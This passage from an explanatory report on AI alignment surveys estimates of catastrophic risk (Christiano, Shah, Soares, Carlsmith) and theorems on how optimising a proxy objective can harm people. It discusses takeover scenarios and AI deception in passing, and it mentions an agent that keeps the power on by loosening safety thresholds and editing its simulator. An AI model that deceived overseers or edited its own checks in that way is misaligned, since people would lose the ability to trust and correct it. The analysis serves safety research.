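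The critic accepted that this works for some problems but doubted it does for most. For example, it is easy to check whether someone has reversed a cryptographic hash function (designed to be easy to compute and hard to undo), but a nearly correct guess gives no hint of the right answer.

In the reply that suggested comparing bad plans, the optimist also accepted that 33 bits was much too low, and gave a 50% chance that the true number was between 1,000 and 100,000 bits. This range is a personal guess, with no calculation behind it. It measures the selection needed to get from the plans an AI would otherwise propose to one that people would approve of, not the amount of information about human values the AI needs.

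Best-of-*n* could never provide 1,000 bits, since it would need more than 10³⁰⁰ samples. Training can, because it changes many small choices at once. If it shifts each token by an average of half a bit, a response of 2,000 tokens moves 1,000 bits from the baseline. A task that needs many bits is therefore not necessarily impossible, particularly if it is long.

Mistakes in judging the plans are a more serious obstacle. Suppose reviewers approve one in every million bad plans. If there are 100 bad plans for each good one, they approve about 10,000 good plans for every bad one, but if there are 10⁵⁰ bad plans for each good one, they approve 10⁴⁴ bad plans for every good one. The optimist suggested checking each plan in several ways, but another participant replied that the checks wouldn't be independent. A plan that misleads one reviewer may well mislead the next for the same reason.

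A commenter in a separate discussion described the number of bits as a direct measure of how far an AI must go beyond familiar behaviour. This is reasonable for small numbers. Developers can sample a base model a few thousand times and see what its best one-in-1,024 responses look like, but they can't do this for a response that the base model would give one time in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

But a request for something improbable doesn't always need much optimisation. Suppose we ask a language model to describe a month in which it rains on the 1st, stays dry on the 2nd, and so on for thirty days. If rain and dry weather are equally likely each day, this exact month has a probability of about one in a billion, or 30 bits. The model can still describe it easily, because each day is ordinary and the prompt already specifies the weather.

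The commenter who gave a version of this example also suggested a more useful one. We could ask the model for a future in which plausible weather changes the turnout in a few important districts, so that voters elect politicians who regulate AI strictly. This might make a dangerous AI less likely in the world the model describes, without requiring much optimisation from the model. The risk is that such convenient weather could also be evidence of interference. Ten coins have a one in 1,024 chance of all showing heads if someone tossed them, but are certain to if someone laid them out that way. The model might likewise treat the weather as evidence that a powerful AI was controlling it, and describe that world instead.

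## How estimates depend on the starting point and on what counts as good (2019–2026)

Nobody can calculate a default for the world as a whole, as they can for a language model, so anyone who estimates the probability that advanced AI will be good for people has to choose a default by judgement. They also have to decide what counts as good. Two people who agree about every event along the way can give probabilities as far apart as 90% and 2% because they define good differently.

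### Starting from what developers want

In 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed four researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he starts from the assumption that people who build an AI will probably build one that tries to do what they want. He also argues that few things can each remove a tenth of the future's expected value, because otherwise almost none would be left. A hundred such things would leave 0.9¹⁰⁰ of it, or about one part in 38,000, and keeping even a tenth of the value allows at most 21. So before considering any argument specific to AI, he doubts that AI is one of these things.

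After looking at the arguments, he guessed that failing to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation. He called this figure "kind of a random number", and on the podcast AXRP (2021) he gave 10% or 20%. The estimate covers only cases where developers try to build an AI that does what they want and get one that isn't trying to, so it leaves out most of the other things people worry about.

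The figure is also an expected loss of value, not a probability of disaster. On AXRP, Christiano described a future that is a compromise between what people want and what a misaligned AI wants, although people might get very little if the AI is far more competent. If such failures removed half of the future's value on average, a 10% expected loss would mean a 20% chance of failure.

Readers found a gap in the argument about tenths when Rohin Shah, another of the four researchers, summarised the interviews in a newsletter. If half of all possible worlds are robust, and the other half are fragile and face a hundred such losses, nearly all the expected value is in the robust worlds. But we still have a one-in-two chance of living in a fragile one. One reader compared this to falling from a 90-storey building. Most of the value lies in the cases where a net happens to be there, but the person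 will almost certainly die. The argument may help us choose which worlds to plan for, but it gives no reason to expect a good outcome. This objection doesn't apply to Christiano's point about what developers want.

His interviewer also asked about the small target. Christiano replied that hardly any possible programs can do your taxes, yet programmers have written some, so people already select heavily from enormous spaces. He thinks a pessimist has to explain why this particular selection is hard. It might be hard because people can't tell an AI that is trying to help from one that is pretending, or because they have no test for whether a result was right. He put the odds that there is a real problem at about two to one.

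Christiano listed several "saving throws", or further chances to avoid disaster even if there is a problem. People might cope with the problem just by trying, work out a solution on paper in advance, or decide not to build AIs that would destroy what they value. If each of these three chances fails half the time, independently of the others, all three fail one time in eight. With a two-in-three chance that there is a problem, the chance of disaster is then about 8%. If the three always fail together, it is 33%. Christiano accepts that the failures are linked, since a society too incompetent to solve the problem may also be too incompetent to hold back from building such AIs. But he adds that partial success in one area can make up for weakness in another.

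### What Shah's 90% covers

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah very roughly estimated a 90% chance that advanced AI will not cause human extinction by optimising against people, even without further work by longtermists (people who give priority to the far future). He made this estimate before adjusting for other researchers' opinions. It doesn't cover other catastrophes AI might cause, such as people slowly handing over the economy to AI until they have no say in how it is run. Shah said this could amount to losing control of the future, but it would not count against his 90% if people survived.

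His default also includes a lot of steering. He expects AI to improve gradually and to fail in smaller ways before it can cause extinction, and he expects ordinary AI researchers to learn from those failures and fix the causes. A 90% chance of a good outcome means that only 0.15 bits of steering are needed beyond what these researchers would do anyway.

Shah knew that others disagreed about whether researchers would fix the causes of problems or just hide the symptoms. He pointed to the large amount of fairness research that followed the discovery that AI systems were treating people unfairly. A reader of his newsletter replied that machine-learning researchers tend to try random fixes until something seems to work. Shah also thought that an AI able to cause extinction would almost certainly have to deceive people, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier AI deceiving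 people.

He gave less weight to two other reasons. He expected more capable AI to use concepts that people also use, such as objects, causes and deception, which would make it easier to understand. He also doubted that future systems would divide neatly into a goal and a general ability to pursue it. Existing systems seemed to him more like collections of habits that training had rewarded. He said he didn't know whether this made them safer, but it made him less confident in arguments about a perfect optimiser given the wrong goal.

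Much of his optimism depended on gradual progress. If AI suddenly became far more capable, he would put the chance of doom at 70%, although he was much less sure of this figure. A good outcome would then need about 1.7 bits of steering. The 70% is consistent with his overall estimate of 10% only if he gave sudden progress a chance of at most about one in seven, since a higher chance would by itself push the total above 10%.

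### Starting from a narrow target

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the claim that few goals would lead to a good future. Soares argued in 2022 that we shouldn't expect even a random intelligent species to care about exactly the complicated thing people care about. He expected AI to do worse than aliens because training selects for skill at tasks that developers hope require intelligence, while evolution selects creatures that survive and reproduce, often in societies, which can produce something like kindness. If developers use anything like present methods and understanding, he expected the result by default to be a universe with almost nothing of value. The title of his 2025 book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same prediction.

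Christiano's default is optimistic and Soares's is pessimistic, and each would need a strong argument to abandon it. They can therefore read the same inconclusive evidence and both stay roughly where they began. Shah wrote in his summary of the interviews that researchers at MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, feel they have very strong arguments, while Christiano finds the same arguments plausible but not very strong evidence.

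### An estimate built from six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises to make his assumptions easier to inspect. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People become able to build AI that can plan, understand its situation and outperform humans at important tasks | 65% |
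| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. The wording of the question matters about as much as this revision. If we assume the first two premises are true, the other four give about 10%, so the original 5% partly reflected the chance that such AI would not arrive by 2070.

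Multiplying premises also builds in a default outcome. In Carlsmith's list, the world avoids this kind of catastrophe if any one of the six premises is false. Someone who starts from a narrow target would list the things that must all go right, and any one failure would lead to a bad outcome. Six steps with a probability of 80% each have a 26% chance of all happening, which makes either catastrophe or a good future look unlikely, depending on which one the steps lead to.

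Expert surveys are also sensitive to wording. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues report a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Another asked for the probability that this will happen because people can't control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10% and the mean 19.4%.

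The event in the second question is one way the event in the first could happen, so it can't be more probable. Different respondents answered the two questions, but the groups were large enough that chance is unlikely to explain why the second median was twice as high. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the event easier to imagine. The survey shows that many researchers take the risk seriously, but we can't use it to determine whether the right figure is 5% or 10%. Under both questions, a future also counts as a success if people survive and keep some power, however far it falls short of what they could have achieved.

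### Seven grades of outcome

Soares used a more detailed scale that he developed with his colleague Rob Bensinger. A Strong Utopia achieves at least 95% of the future's potential value. A Weak Utopia achieves less than that but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations. A Pretty Good future is at least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022. Two "Meh" grades cover futures that are worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, one with plenty of conscious experience and one with little or none. A Weak Dystopia is worse than an empty universe, and a Strong Dystopia is about as bad as physics allows.

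He then gave rough odds for a future in which people never build superintelligent AI. He didn't think this future was realistic, but the odds show how much the standard and the default can change the result. He considered one version in which people stay in control of the future and another that includes an 80% chance that aliens or their AI eventually take over. The percentages below come from his odds, and the conversion to bits is an illustration.

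| Minimum standard | People stay in control | Aliens may take over |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than an empty universe | 99%, or 0.02 bits | 97%, or 0.04 bits |
| Pretty Good | 85%, or 0.2 bits | 39%, or 1.3 bits |
| Weak Utopia | 82%, or 0.3 bits | 18%, or 2.5 bits |
| Strong Utopia | 14%, or 2.9 bits | 3%, or 5.0 bits |

The people in the first version are equally good at steering in every row. They need about 2.6 more bits to reach a Strong Utopia than a Weak Utopia because they are aiming at a smaller target. Soares thinks they would need superintelligent AI to reliably get close to the best possible future, so he wants people to build it eventually, once they know how to align it.

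Bensinger's scenario of a misaligned AI also depends on how he defines "misaligned". If an AI does what people want even though nobody tried to steer it, he would call it aligned by default and leave it out of the scenario. A forecast for misaligned AI is therefore much more pessimistic than a forecast for AI in general if many systems turn out well by luck.

### Why the best futures might be rare

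*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes a belief, common among people who expect superintelligent AI, that the outcome will be all or nothing, depending on whether someone solves alignment. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that people could avoid extinction and still lose most of what they might have achieved.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A mostly-great future is worth at least 0.5, and a near-best future, or eutopia, is worth at least 0.9. These values represent choices between gambles, so an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction is better than the certainty of a future worth less than 0.5. They admit that this makes their conclusion hard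 to accept, because many futures that seem wonderful would have to be worth less than such a gamble.

They measure the size of the target by asking how likely a mostly-great future would be if people survived but made no more serious effort than today to bring about the best outcomes. They call a moral view fussy if the answer is very low, say less than 1%. In this report's terms, the futures possible under those conditions form the default distribution, and reaching a mostly-great future on a fussy view requires more than 6.6 bits of steering.

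Their main explanation for why the target might be small is that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. In their simplest model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Their figures match a model with five factors, where the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03. In that model, a future better than three-quarters of the others scores 0.034.

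In the same model, a future at the 99.99th percentile scores about 0.64, so a mostly-great future has to score at least half that, or 0.32. About one future in 160 does (7.3 bits), which makes the model fussy by their definition. A near-best future has to score at least 0.58, and only about one in 3,800 does (11.9 bits).

These numbers depend on the assumption that a factor is as likely to be terrible as excellent. Suppose instead that each of five factors has an 80% chance of going well, and that a flaw in any one of them removes most of the future's value. If the factors are independent, the chance that all five go well is 0.8⁵, or 33%, which is only 1.6 bits. If a future with one flaw is still good enough, the chance of a good outcome rises to 74%. If the factors are linked, the chance that all five go well could be anywhere from zero, when exactly one always goes wrong, to 80%, when they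 always go well or badly together.

The five factors can be combined with the other standards people use. Suppose, for illustration, that people have a 90% chance of avoiding extinction and, if they do, an 80% chance of doing well. If they do well, they have a 33% chance of getting all five factors right and achieving most of the available value. If they achieve that, they have a 10% chance of achieving nearly all of it.

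| Standard | Chance (invented figures) | Steering needed |
|---|---|---|
| No extinction | 90% | 0.15 bits |
| People do well | 72% | 0.5 bits |
| Most of the achievable value | 24% | 2.1 bits |
| Nearly all of it | 2.4% | 5.4 bits |

Two people could believe every figure in this example and still give estimates of 90% and 2.4%. But different standards can't fully explain the dispute between Shah and Soares. Soares expects the first powerful AIs to kill everyone unless developers change course, so he and Shah also disagree about the first row.

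### Whether abundance would be enough

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" to test a natural objection to their view, that people would do well almost automatically if they were rich and free. In it, a hundred billion people live happily, with almost no suffering, war or environmental damage, and can do nearly anything that doesn't harm others. Many people would be satisfied with this world and wouldn't mind much how everyone chose to live.

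They reply that such a society could make an enormous moral mistake without its members noticing or objecting. It might treat conscious digital minds as property. If it gave those minds full voting rights instead, they might soon outnumber humans and steer society away from human values, which would be a disaster under some moral views. It might also remain small. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, a civilisation that fills only the Milky Way achieves about one part in 20 billion of what was possible. Abundance doesn't fix these mistakes, because the people who make them may already have everything they want for themselves.

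They then look for a moral view that is easier to satisfy. A ceiling on the total value of the universe doesn't help much. The universe is probably so large that humanity can make only a tiny difference to the total, and over such a small range, value still grows almost in proportion to what humanity does. A view with a ceiling on humanity's own contribution is also hard to satisfy if it counts good and bad things separately, each with its own ceiling, because a vast civilisation can then lose half its value through one star system's worth of suffering.

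A view is more forgiving if it subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, but this has an odd consequence. Suppose a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel out a million galaxies of happiness, so that the future is no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then make that future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that forgiving views are possible but not very plausible.

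Their case is strong against the claim that any rich and free society must be close to the best possible one. It is less convincing as a reason to deny that the common-sense utopia is good. Someone who thinks a happy Earth is worth nearly as much as a happy galaxy may find the oddities of that view easier to accept than a standard that makes the happy Earth almost worthless.

Under moral uncertainty, whether a common-sense utopia counts as mostly great depends on how the moral views are compared. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, someone gives equal weight to three moral views, under which the utopia is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so the utopia barely counts as mostly great. But this average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this assumption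 because it would have required people to give far less weight to the first view when astronomers discovered that the universe was much bigger than they had thought. Other ways to compare the views give the first view more influence.

Their default leaves out any increase in deliberate efforts to reach the best outcomes, so they aren't claiming that people will miss the target. People might come to agree on what is valuable and aim for it, or groups with different values might trade so that each gets most of what it wants. The bits measure how much of this help a mostly-great future would need.

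### Small errors and missing parts

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace questions whether slightly wrong values would ruin the future. She points out that Yudkowsky's examples of fragility remove a whole value, such as boredom. They don't show what happens if every value is present but a little inaccurate, which seems a more likely result of training an AI on large amounts of data. She compares values to faces. A face without a nose looks terribly wrong, but image generators trained on photographs rarely leave out the nose.

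The multiplicative model partly supports her. A missing factor still ruins the product, but if all five factors are at 0.95, the product is 0.77, well above the threshold for a mostly-great future. So even if value is a product, small errors in each factor may not matter much.

People who think value is fragile reply that a small error in an AI's goal can become a large error in the outcome. An image generator produces faces that resemble its training data, but a powerful optimiser searches for whatever scores highest, which may not resemble anything in the data. The rail agent described earlier matched people's judgements on three of its four settings, but it gave the highest value to the crash.

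Suppose people want a city with both homes and parks, and its value is proportional to the share of land used for homes multiplied by the share used for parks. The best city uses half its land for each. If an AI uses the same formula but gives homes slightly too much importance, it might use 55% of the land for homes, and the city would still have 99% of its possible value. Now suppose a second AI adds the two shares instead, with a weight of 0.55 for homes and 0.45 for parks. It will cover all the land with homes, and the city will be worth nothing by people's standard. Both AIs give homes and parks nearly the right weights, but only the first has learned that people need some of each.

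An AI with nearly human values could do worse than one with completely alien values. In response to Soares's grades, one commenter gave misaligned superintelligent AI a 30% chance of producing a Weak Dystopia, and said the figure would have been close to 50% if they had ignored other people's views. The commenter reasoned that developers often train AI on goals that mean something to people, such as predicting what humans will do. An AI that optimises a distorted version of such a goal might fill the universe with minds that suffer, while one that maximises only paperclips would leave it empty of minds.

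## How exactly a safe objective must be specified (2020–2026)

The AI that covered a whole city with homes had nearly the right goal and produced a worthless result. We can't tell from one example how accurate a goal has to be, or how often a small error does that much harm. In several papers since 2020, researchers have tried to answer these questions by proving theorems about simplified worlds. Each paper defines a true measure of value and a proxy for it, then shows what happens to the true value when something optimises the proxy.

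### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world as a list of attributes that people care about. People always prefer more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so at some point a robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The robot's proxy objective includes only some attributes, perhaps because the designers can't measure the others.

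Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of these four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, which represents limits such as users' attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to increase revenue and engagement quality.

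For example, suppose revenue and quality start at 1, while diversity and well-being start at 7. The squares add up to 100 and the total value is 16. Moving resources towards revenue and quality at first raises the total, which reaches 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy is still rising, so the system continues until revenue and quality are at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

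If the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, so the robot would not yet have reached the best state according to the proxy.

The loss can be far greater when attributes have further to fall. Suppose *x* and *y* measure how far two attributes are above or below today's level, *x* + *y* can't exceed zero, and value is −(2⁻ˣ + 2⁻ʸ), which is −2 today. An optimiser that maximises only *x* will push *y* down as far as it can. Value drops to −2.5 if *y* can fall by 1, to about −1,024 if it can fall by 10, and to about −1 million if it can fall by 20.

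Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which losses like this have no limit. Ignoring any lower limits on the attributes, the set of feasible states at or above each level of value must be compact. This means roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to states that are either infeasible or below that level. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes value below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set isn't compact for some level, the result fails for at least one incomplete proxy. Compactness is likely when each extra unit of an attribute matters less to people than the last, or requires giving up more of the others.

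### What people have to lose

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) also asks when maximising a proxy is harmful. Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition, because it can hold when maximising the proxy is harmless and fail when maximising it does a lot of harm.

Suppose people care equally about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*. Neither can be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20, so the compactness condition holds. The best state has both at about 3.3, for a total of 6.6. An optimiser that ignores beauty ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero. If both started at 3, the total falls from 6 to 4.25, but if both started at 2, it rises slightly from 4. The optimiser can't do any more damage because beauty can't fall below zero.

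Compactness also fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. If we squeeze all the totals into a scale from 0 to 1 without changing their order, the theorem no longer applies, even though people still prefer the same states and the optimiser still ends up in the same corner.

Neth's alternative, Actual Balance, compares the final state with the present one. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its lowest level today, and every possible state with that attribute at its lowest level is worse than today's. Since full optimisation of the proxy drives omitted attributes to their lowest levels, it must then leave people worse off than they are now. Actual Balance holds when happiness and beauty both start at 3 but not when they start at 2. The condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, but it is plausible for some attributes. If an AI's goal leaves out breathable air,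 for example, no gain elsewhere is likely to make up for losing all of it. Whether the condition holds depends on how much people have already arranged to suit themselves, as does the slope on the delivery robot's street.

Both analyses mainly concern proxies that leave something out. Neth points out that a proxy can also include every attribute but combine them crudely. Someone who doesn't know how much happiness matters compared with beauty might add them together. Such a proxy is closer to the slightly inaccurate values that Katja Grace thought training was likely to produce.

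### One wrong value

Cross and colleagues consider an agent whose values are a proxy for people's values. Researchers train the agent until the two match closely enough, then let it optimise the world with power *k*. The optimisation can follow any rule for shifting probability between states that meets three conditions. At *k* = 0 the starting distribution doesn't change, raising *k* never lowers the average value by the agent's own standard, and probability concentrates on the states the agent values most as *k* grows without limit.

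They call the agent's values catastrophic if human value falls to its worst possible level in this limit, whatever the starting distribution and whichever rule the agent uses. A milder term, η-catastrophic, applies if human value ends at or below a chosen number η.

The agent at the railway junction has catastrophic values because it rates the crash highest, though it otherwise shares people's values. The table below extends the earlier calculation to greater power and compares this agent with one that has people's values. Both agents shift probability by the same rule as before, the Boltzmann rule, and all four settings start out equally likely.

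| *k* | Chance of a crash | Average value to people | Average if the agent had people's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The average tends to zero as *k* increases. If the agent had people's values, the same increase in power would bring the average to 0.90, the best available.

Cross and colleagues prove that in a finite world where people rate every state below 1 (perfect) and don't rate all states equally, catastrophic values can pass the test whenever it tolerates even one wrong state. An example is a set of values that matches people's exactly, except that it rates the worst state 1. A junction with twenty switches has 2²⁰ settings, so an agent could agree with people on 99.9999% of them and still steer towards the worst one.

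The result is less severe if people rate some states as perfect. Suppose they gave 1.0 to letting both trains run straight, and the agent agreed but also gave 1.0 to the crash. Starting from equal probabilities, the Boltzmann rule would move towards an even split between the two, giving an average human value of 0.5. This isn't catastrophic by the definition, because another permitted rule would always choose the perfect setting. If people use at least three different ratings, the agent's values are catastrophic only if they are wrong about every perfect state and at least one other. If 1,000 of the 2²⁰ settings were perfect, the agent's values would need 1,001 errors to be catastrophic, and would still match human ratings for 99.9% of settings.

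But counting errors is a poor way to judge a proxy, because an agent that rates every setting 1% too low disagrees with people everywhere but makes the same choices. Cross and colleagues therefore also consider a test that ignores small differences. The state of the world is now a point in a space with any number of dimensions, and values vary continuously between 0 and 1. The test samples states from a smooth distribution and requires the probability that the agent's values differ from people's by more than α to be less than β.

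Catastrophic values can pass this test however small α and β are. The proof starts with people's values and trims the extremes slightly, so that the states people rate best score just under 1. It then adds a narrow spike that reaches 1 at the state people consider worst. A second spike, down to 0 at another state, keeps the scale complete. Both spikes can be made so narrow that the test will nearly always miss them. Checking the worst state directly doesn't fix this, because the first spike can be placed right beside it, at a state whose human value is as close to the minimum as we like.

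These theorems show that harmful proxies exist, but not that training would find one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the proxy in their proof as not particularly natural. They expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to agree well with people. Estimating the chance of a harmful proxy would require a probability distribution over the values that training might produce, which their model doesn't include.

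A stricter test can also be useful because an AI that selects weakly is unlikely to land on a narrow spike. Suppose an AI starts from the same distribution that the testers sample from and selects with *s* bits, as a quantiliser does. The chance that it ends up where its values differ from people's by more than α is then at most β × 2ˢ, by the earlier bound on selection. If β is one in a million, 10 bits of selection raise this chance to at most about one in 1,000, while 20 bits can make it a certainty. The theorem covers unlimited power, so it gives little guidance about an AI that selects with only a few bits.

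### Wrong trade-offs

Cross and colleagues also study the crude but complete proxies that Neth said were missing. An agent with such a proxy cares about every attribute that people care about and always prefers more of each, but it may trade them off differently. In one example, an agent buys a restaurant's ingredients on a fixed budget and cares about the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction.

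In an invented example, an agent can choose between 50 meals with a satisfaction of 9, 100 meals with a satisfaction of 8, and 300 meals with a satisfaction of 0. The owners count one point for each meal and 40 for each unit of satisfaction. The agent also counts one point for each meal, but only 10 for each unit of satisfaction.

| Meals | Satisfaction | Owners' score | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
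| 50 | 9 | 410 | 140 |
| 100 | 8 | 420 | 180 |
| 300 | 0 | 300 | 300 |

The agent serves 300 meals that nobody enjoys. It cares about the right things, but it chooses the plan the owners consider the worst of the three.

The general theorem applies when the possible levels of the attributes are bounded. For any state where no attribute can rise without another falling, there is then a proxy of this kind that leads a powerful agent to that state. The harm such a proxy can do therefore depends on how little people value the worst of these states. If all of these states seem acceptable to people, no proxy that includes every attribute can do much harm.

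Mentioning every attribute does give some protection. The agent won't waste anything, and it usually can't reach the very worst state. If the restaurant could also serve no meals, both the owners and the agent would rank that below serving 300 unpleasant ones. For a proxy of this kind to be fully catastrophic, the possible states must include one that is neither at least as good nor at least as bad as another state on every attribute. Cross and colleagues say this is possible but not very natural.

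### The price of an objective in bits

Marklund and colleagues derive the minimum that people would have to communicate to avoid bad proxies, which can't be inferred from a proof that such proxies exist. They measure it by the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy reward. The true reward gives each outcome a number from −1 to 1 according to the designer's preferences. The agent receives only the proxy, learns how the world works, and then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

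Their definition of catastrophe again uses two reference points. Contemporary value is the most that a policy can achieve on average if it was chosen without information about the world or the designer's preferences. Primordial value is the most that a capable agent can achieve on average while maximising a reward function that contains none of this information. The humanoid robot that fell over illustrates the first, and the superintelligent robot that maximised the scores of an untrained network illustrates the second. A catastrophe is any result below a threshold between these two values. An agent that deliberately minimised the true reward might do much worse.

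The theorem also uses the attainability of an outcome, which is the chance that an agent trying to bring it about could succeed if it knew exactly how the world works, averaged over all the ways the world might work. An objective that identifies only one safe outcome is rarely enough, as with the customer whose building might be locked.

Let *V* be the threshold, *b* the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and *a* the attainability of the most attainable outcome. To perform at or above the threshold, the agent needs a proxy for which

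information ≥ (1/*a*) × [*V* log₂(*V*/*b*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *b*))].

The part in square brackets is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability *V* and one that lands heads with probability *b*.

Marklund and colleagues explain the formula with a toy problem, restated here as a story about a traveller. The traveller will arrive in one of a million towns, and nobody knows which. Each well has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being safe, independently of the others. The locals usually give strangers safe water, so a traveller who arrives with no plan does well. But this traveller ignores the locals and always goes to the well in town that a guidebook ranks highest. The guidebook's writers have to finish it before the journey.

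If the guidebook ranks the wells at random, the traveller finds a safe one 0.1% of the time. Suppose the makers want to raise this to 50%. For any one town, that takes at least 3.98 bits of information about its wells, which is the part of the formula in square brackets. Knowing about the wells in one town reveals nothing about those in another, so the bits needed for each town add up. The makers can't save bits by covering some towns well and others badly, because each further improvement to a town's entry takes more bits than the last. The guidebook therefore needs at least 3.98 million bits for its million towns. In the theorem, the wells are outcomes, and the town determines which of them are attainable.

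| *b* | Attainability, *a* | Minimum information when *V* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 bits, or 0.5 kilobytes |
| 0.001 | 1 in a million | 4 million bits, or 0.5 megabytes |
| 0.000001 | 1 in a million | 9 million bits, or 1.1 megabytes |
| 0.001 | 1 in a trillion | 4 trillion bits, or 0.5 terabytes |

Half a megabyte is roughly the size of a novel in plain text, so the theorem doesn't by itself imply that a safe objective is out of reach. The result is extremely sensitive to attainability. Making *b* a thousand times smaller only about doubles the minimum, but making outcomes a thousand times less attainable multiplies it by a thousand. (Letting the length of the message vary hardly helps. It could save about 23 bits of the 4 million on average.)

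Marklund and colleagues expect the real numbers to be enormous. They suggest a contingency plan for their coding agent might have to list millions or billions of its terabyte-sized outcomes. But these figures are rough judgements, and nobody has measured the attainability of a whole future.

### How far the assumptions carry the result

The most restrictive assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. This rules out learning any general rule about what people want. If every safe well had a green lid, the guidebook would need only one sentence to cover all million towns. Real preferences contain many such regularities. For example, someone who doesn't want a blackout on Monday almost certainly doesn't want one on Tuesday.

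Marklund and colleagues accept this limitation and prove a second theorem that allows some generalisation. The agent now knows how to divide outcomes into groups whose outcomes all have the same true reward. Learning the reward of one outcome therefore reveals the reward of every other outcome in its group, but still nothing about any other group. The formula stays the same, except that *a* is now the attainability of the most attainable group.

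They argue that this makes little difference, but the argument depends on another strong assumption, that outcomes in the same group are attainable in exactly the same circumstances, so that a group is no easier to reach than any of its members. If instead each outcome is independently attainable one time in a million, a group of 1,000 outcomes is attainable about one time in 1,000, and the minimum falls from 4 million bits to about 4,000. With a million outcomes in each group, it falls to about 6 bits.

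The truth presumably lies between these extremes. Groups of outcomes that are easy to reach tend to be broad, and broad groups are less likely to be uniformly good. For example, "the power stays on" is easy to achieve in many circumstances, but it includes futures in which the agent keeps the power on by loosening safety thresholds and editing the simulator, so people wouldn't value everything in the group equally. The minimum number of bits could be anywhere from trivial to prohibitive, depending on how many outcomes a simple description can cover without including bad ones. Some of the required bits could come from human writing and choices in an AI's training data rather than from instructions written for the purpose.

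The theorem also assumes that we can learn nothing about what is attainable from knowing what people want. That seems doubtful, because people have spent centuries building things they want, such as hospitals and power grids, and often want things because they know they can get them.

The theorem assumes an agent that maximises perfectly, knows how the world works, and is rewarded only for outcomes. It doesn't cover an AI that imitates human actions, or one too limited to find the strange outcomes that score highest. Developers often stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters, which isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a model would behave as if it were pursuing a goal. Their formula shows how exactly a safe goal must be specified for an AI that does pursue its goal without limit.

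Finally, the designer has to specify the objective before the agent learns about the world, which is why the guidebook is so long. If the traveller could phone home on arrival and describe the local wells, the makers could pick the best of 1,024 with a ten-bit answer. At least one of those wells would be safe about 64% of the time, which is better than the target of 50%. The makers would need ten bits instead of 4 million because they would no longer have to prepare for towns the traveller never visits.

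### Stopping early and asking again

A third theorem by Marklund and colleagues, Goldilocks' Law, shows that a poor proxy can still be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. The agent starts with a mix of the best uninformed policies and is penalised for its KL divergence from that mix. The weight of the proxy reward relative to the penalty, λ, plays the same role as *k* in the Boltzmann rule. However few bits the designer can supply, there is a proxy and a positive λ for which the agent does better than contemporary value, as long as some of the starting policies can turn out better than others.

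The proof uses a proxy made of a small fraction of the true reward plus a lot of random noise. The noise favours bad policies as often as good ones, so its effects cancel on average when λ is very small, leaving a slight shift towards good policies. This matches the rise at the start of Gao and colleagues' curves, but the theorem doesn't give the size of the gain, and it doesn't apply to every poor proxy. On the railway, the agent gives its highest value to the state that people value least. This error isn't random noise, and with only four settings it makes the agent's values slightly negatively correlated with people's, so human value falls as soon as the agent begins to optimise.

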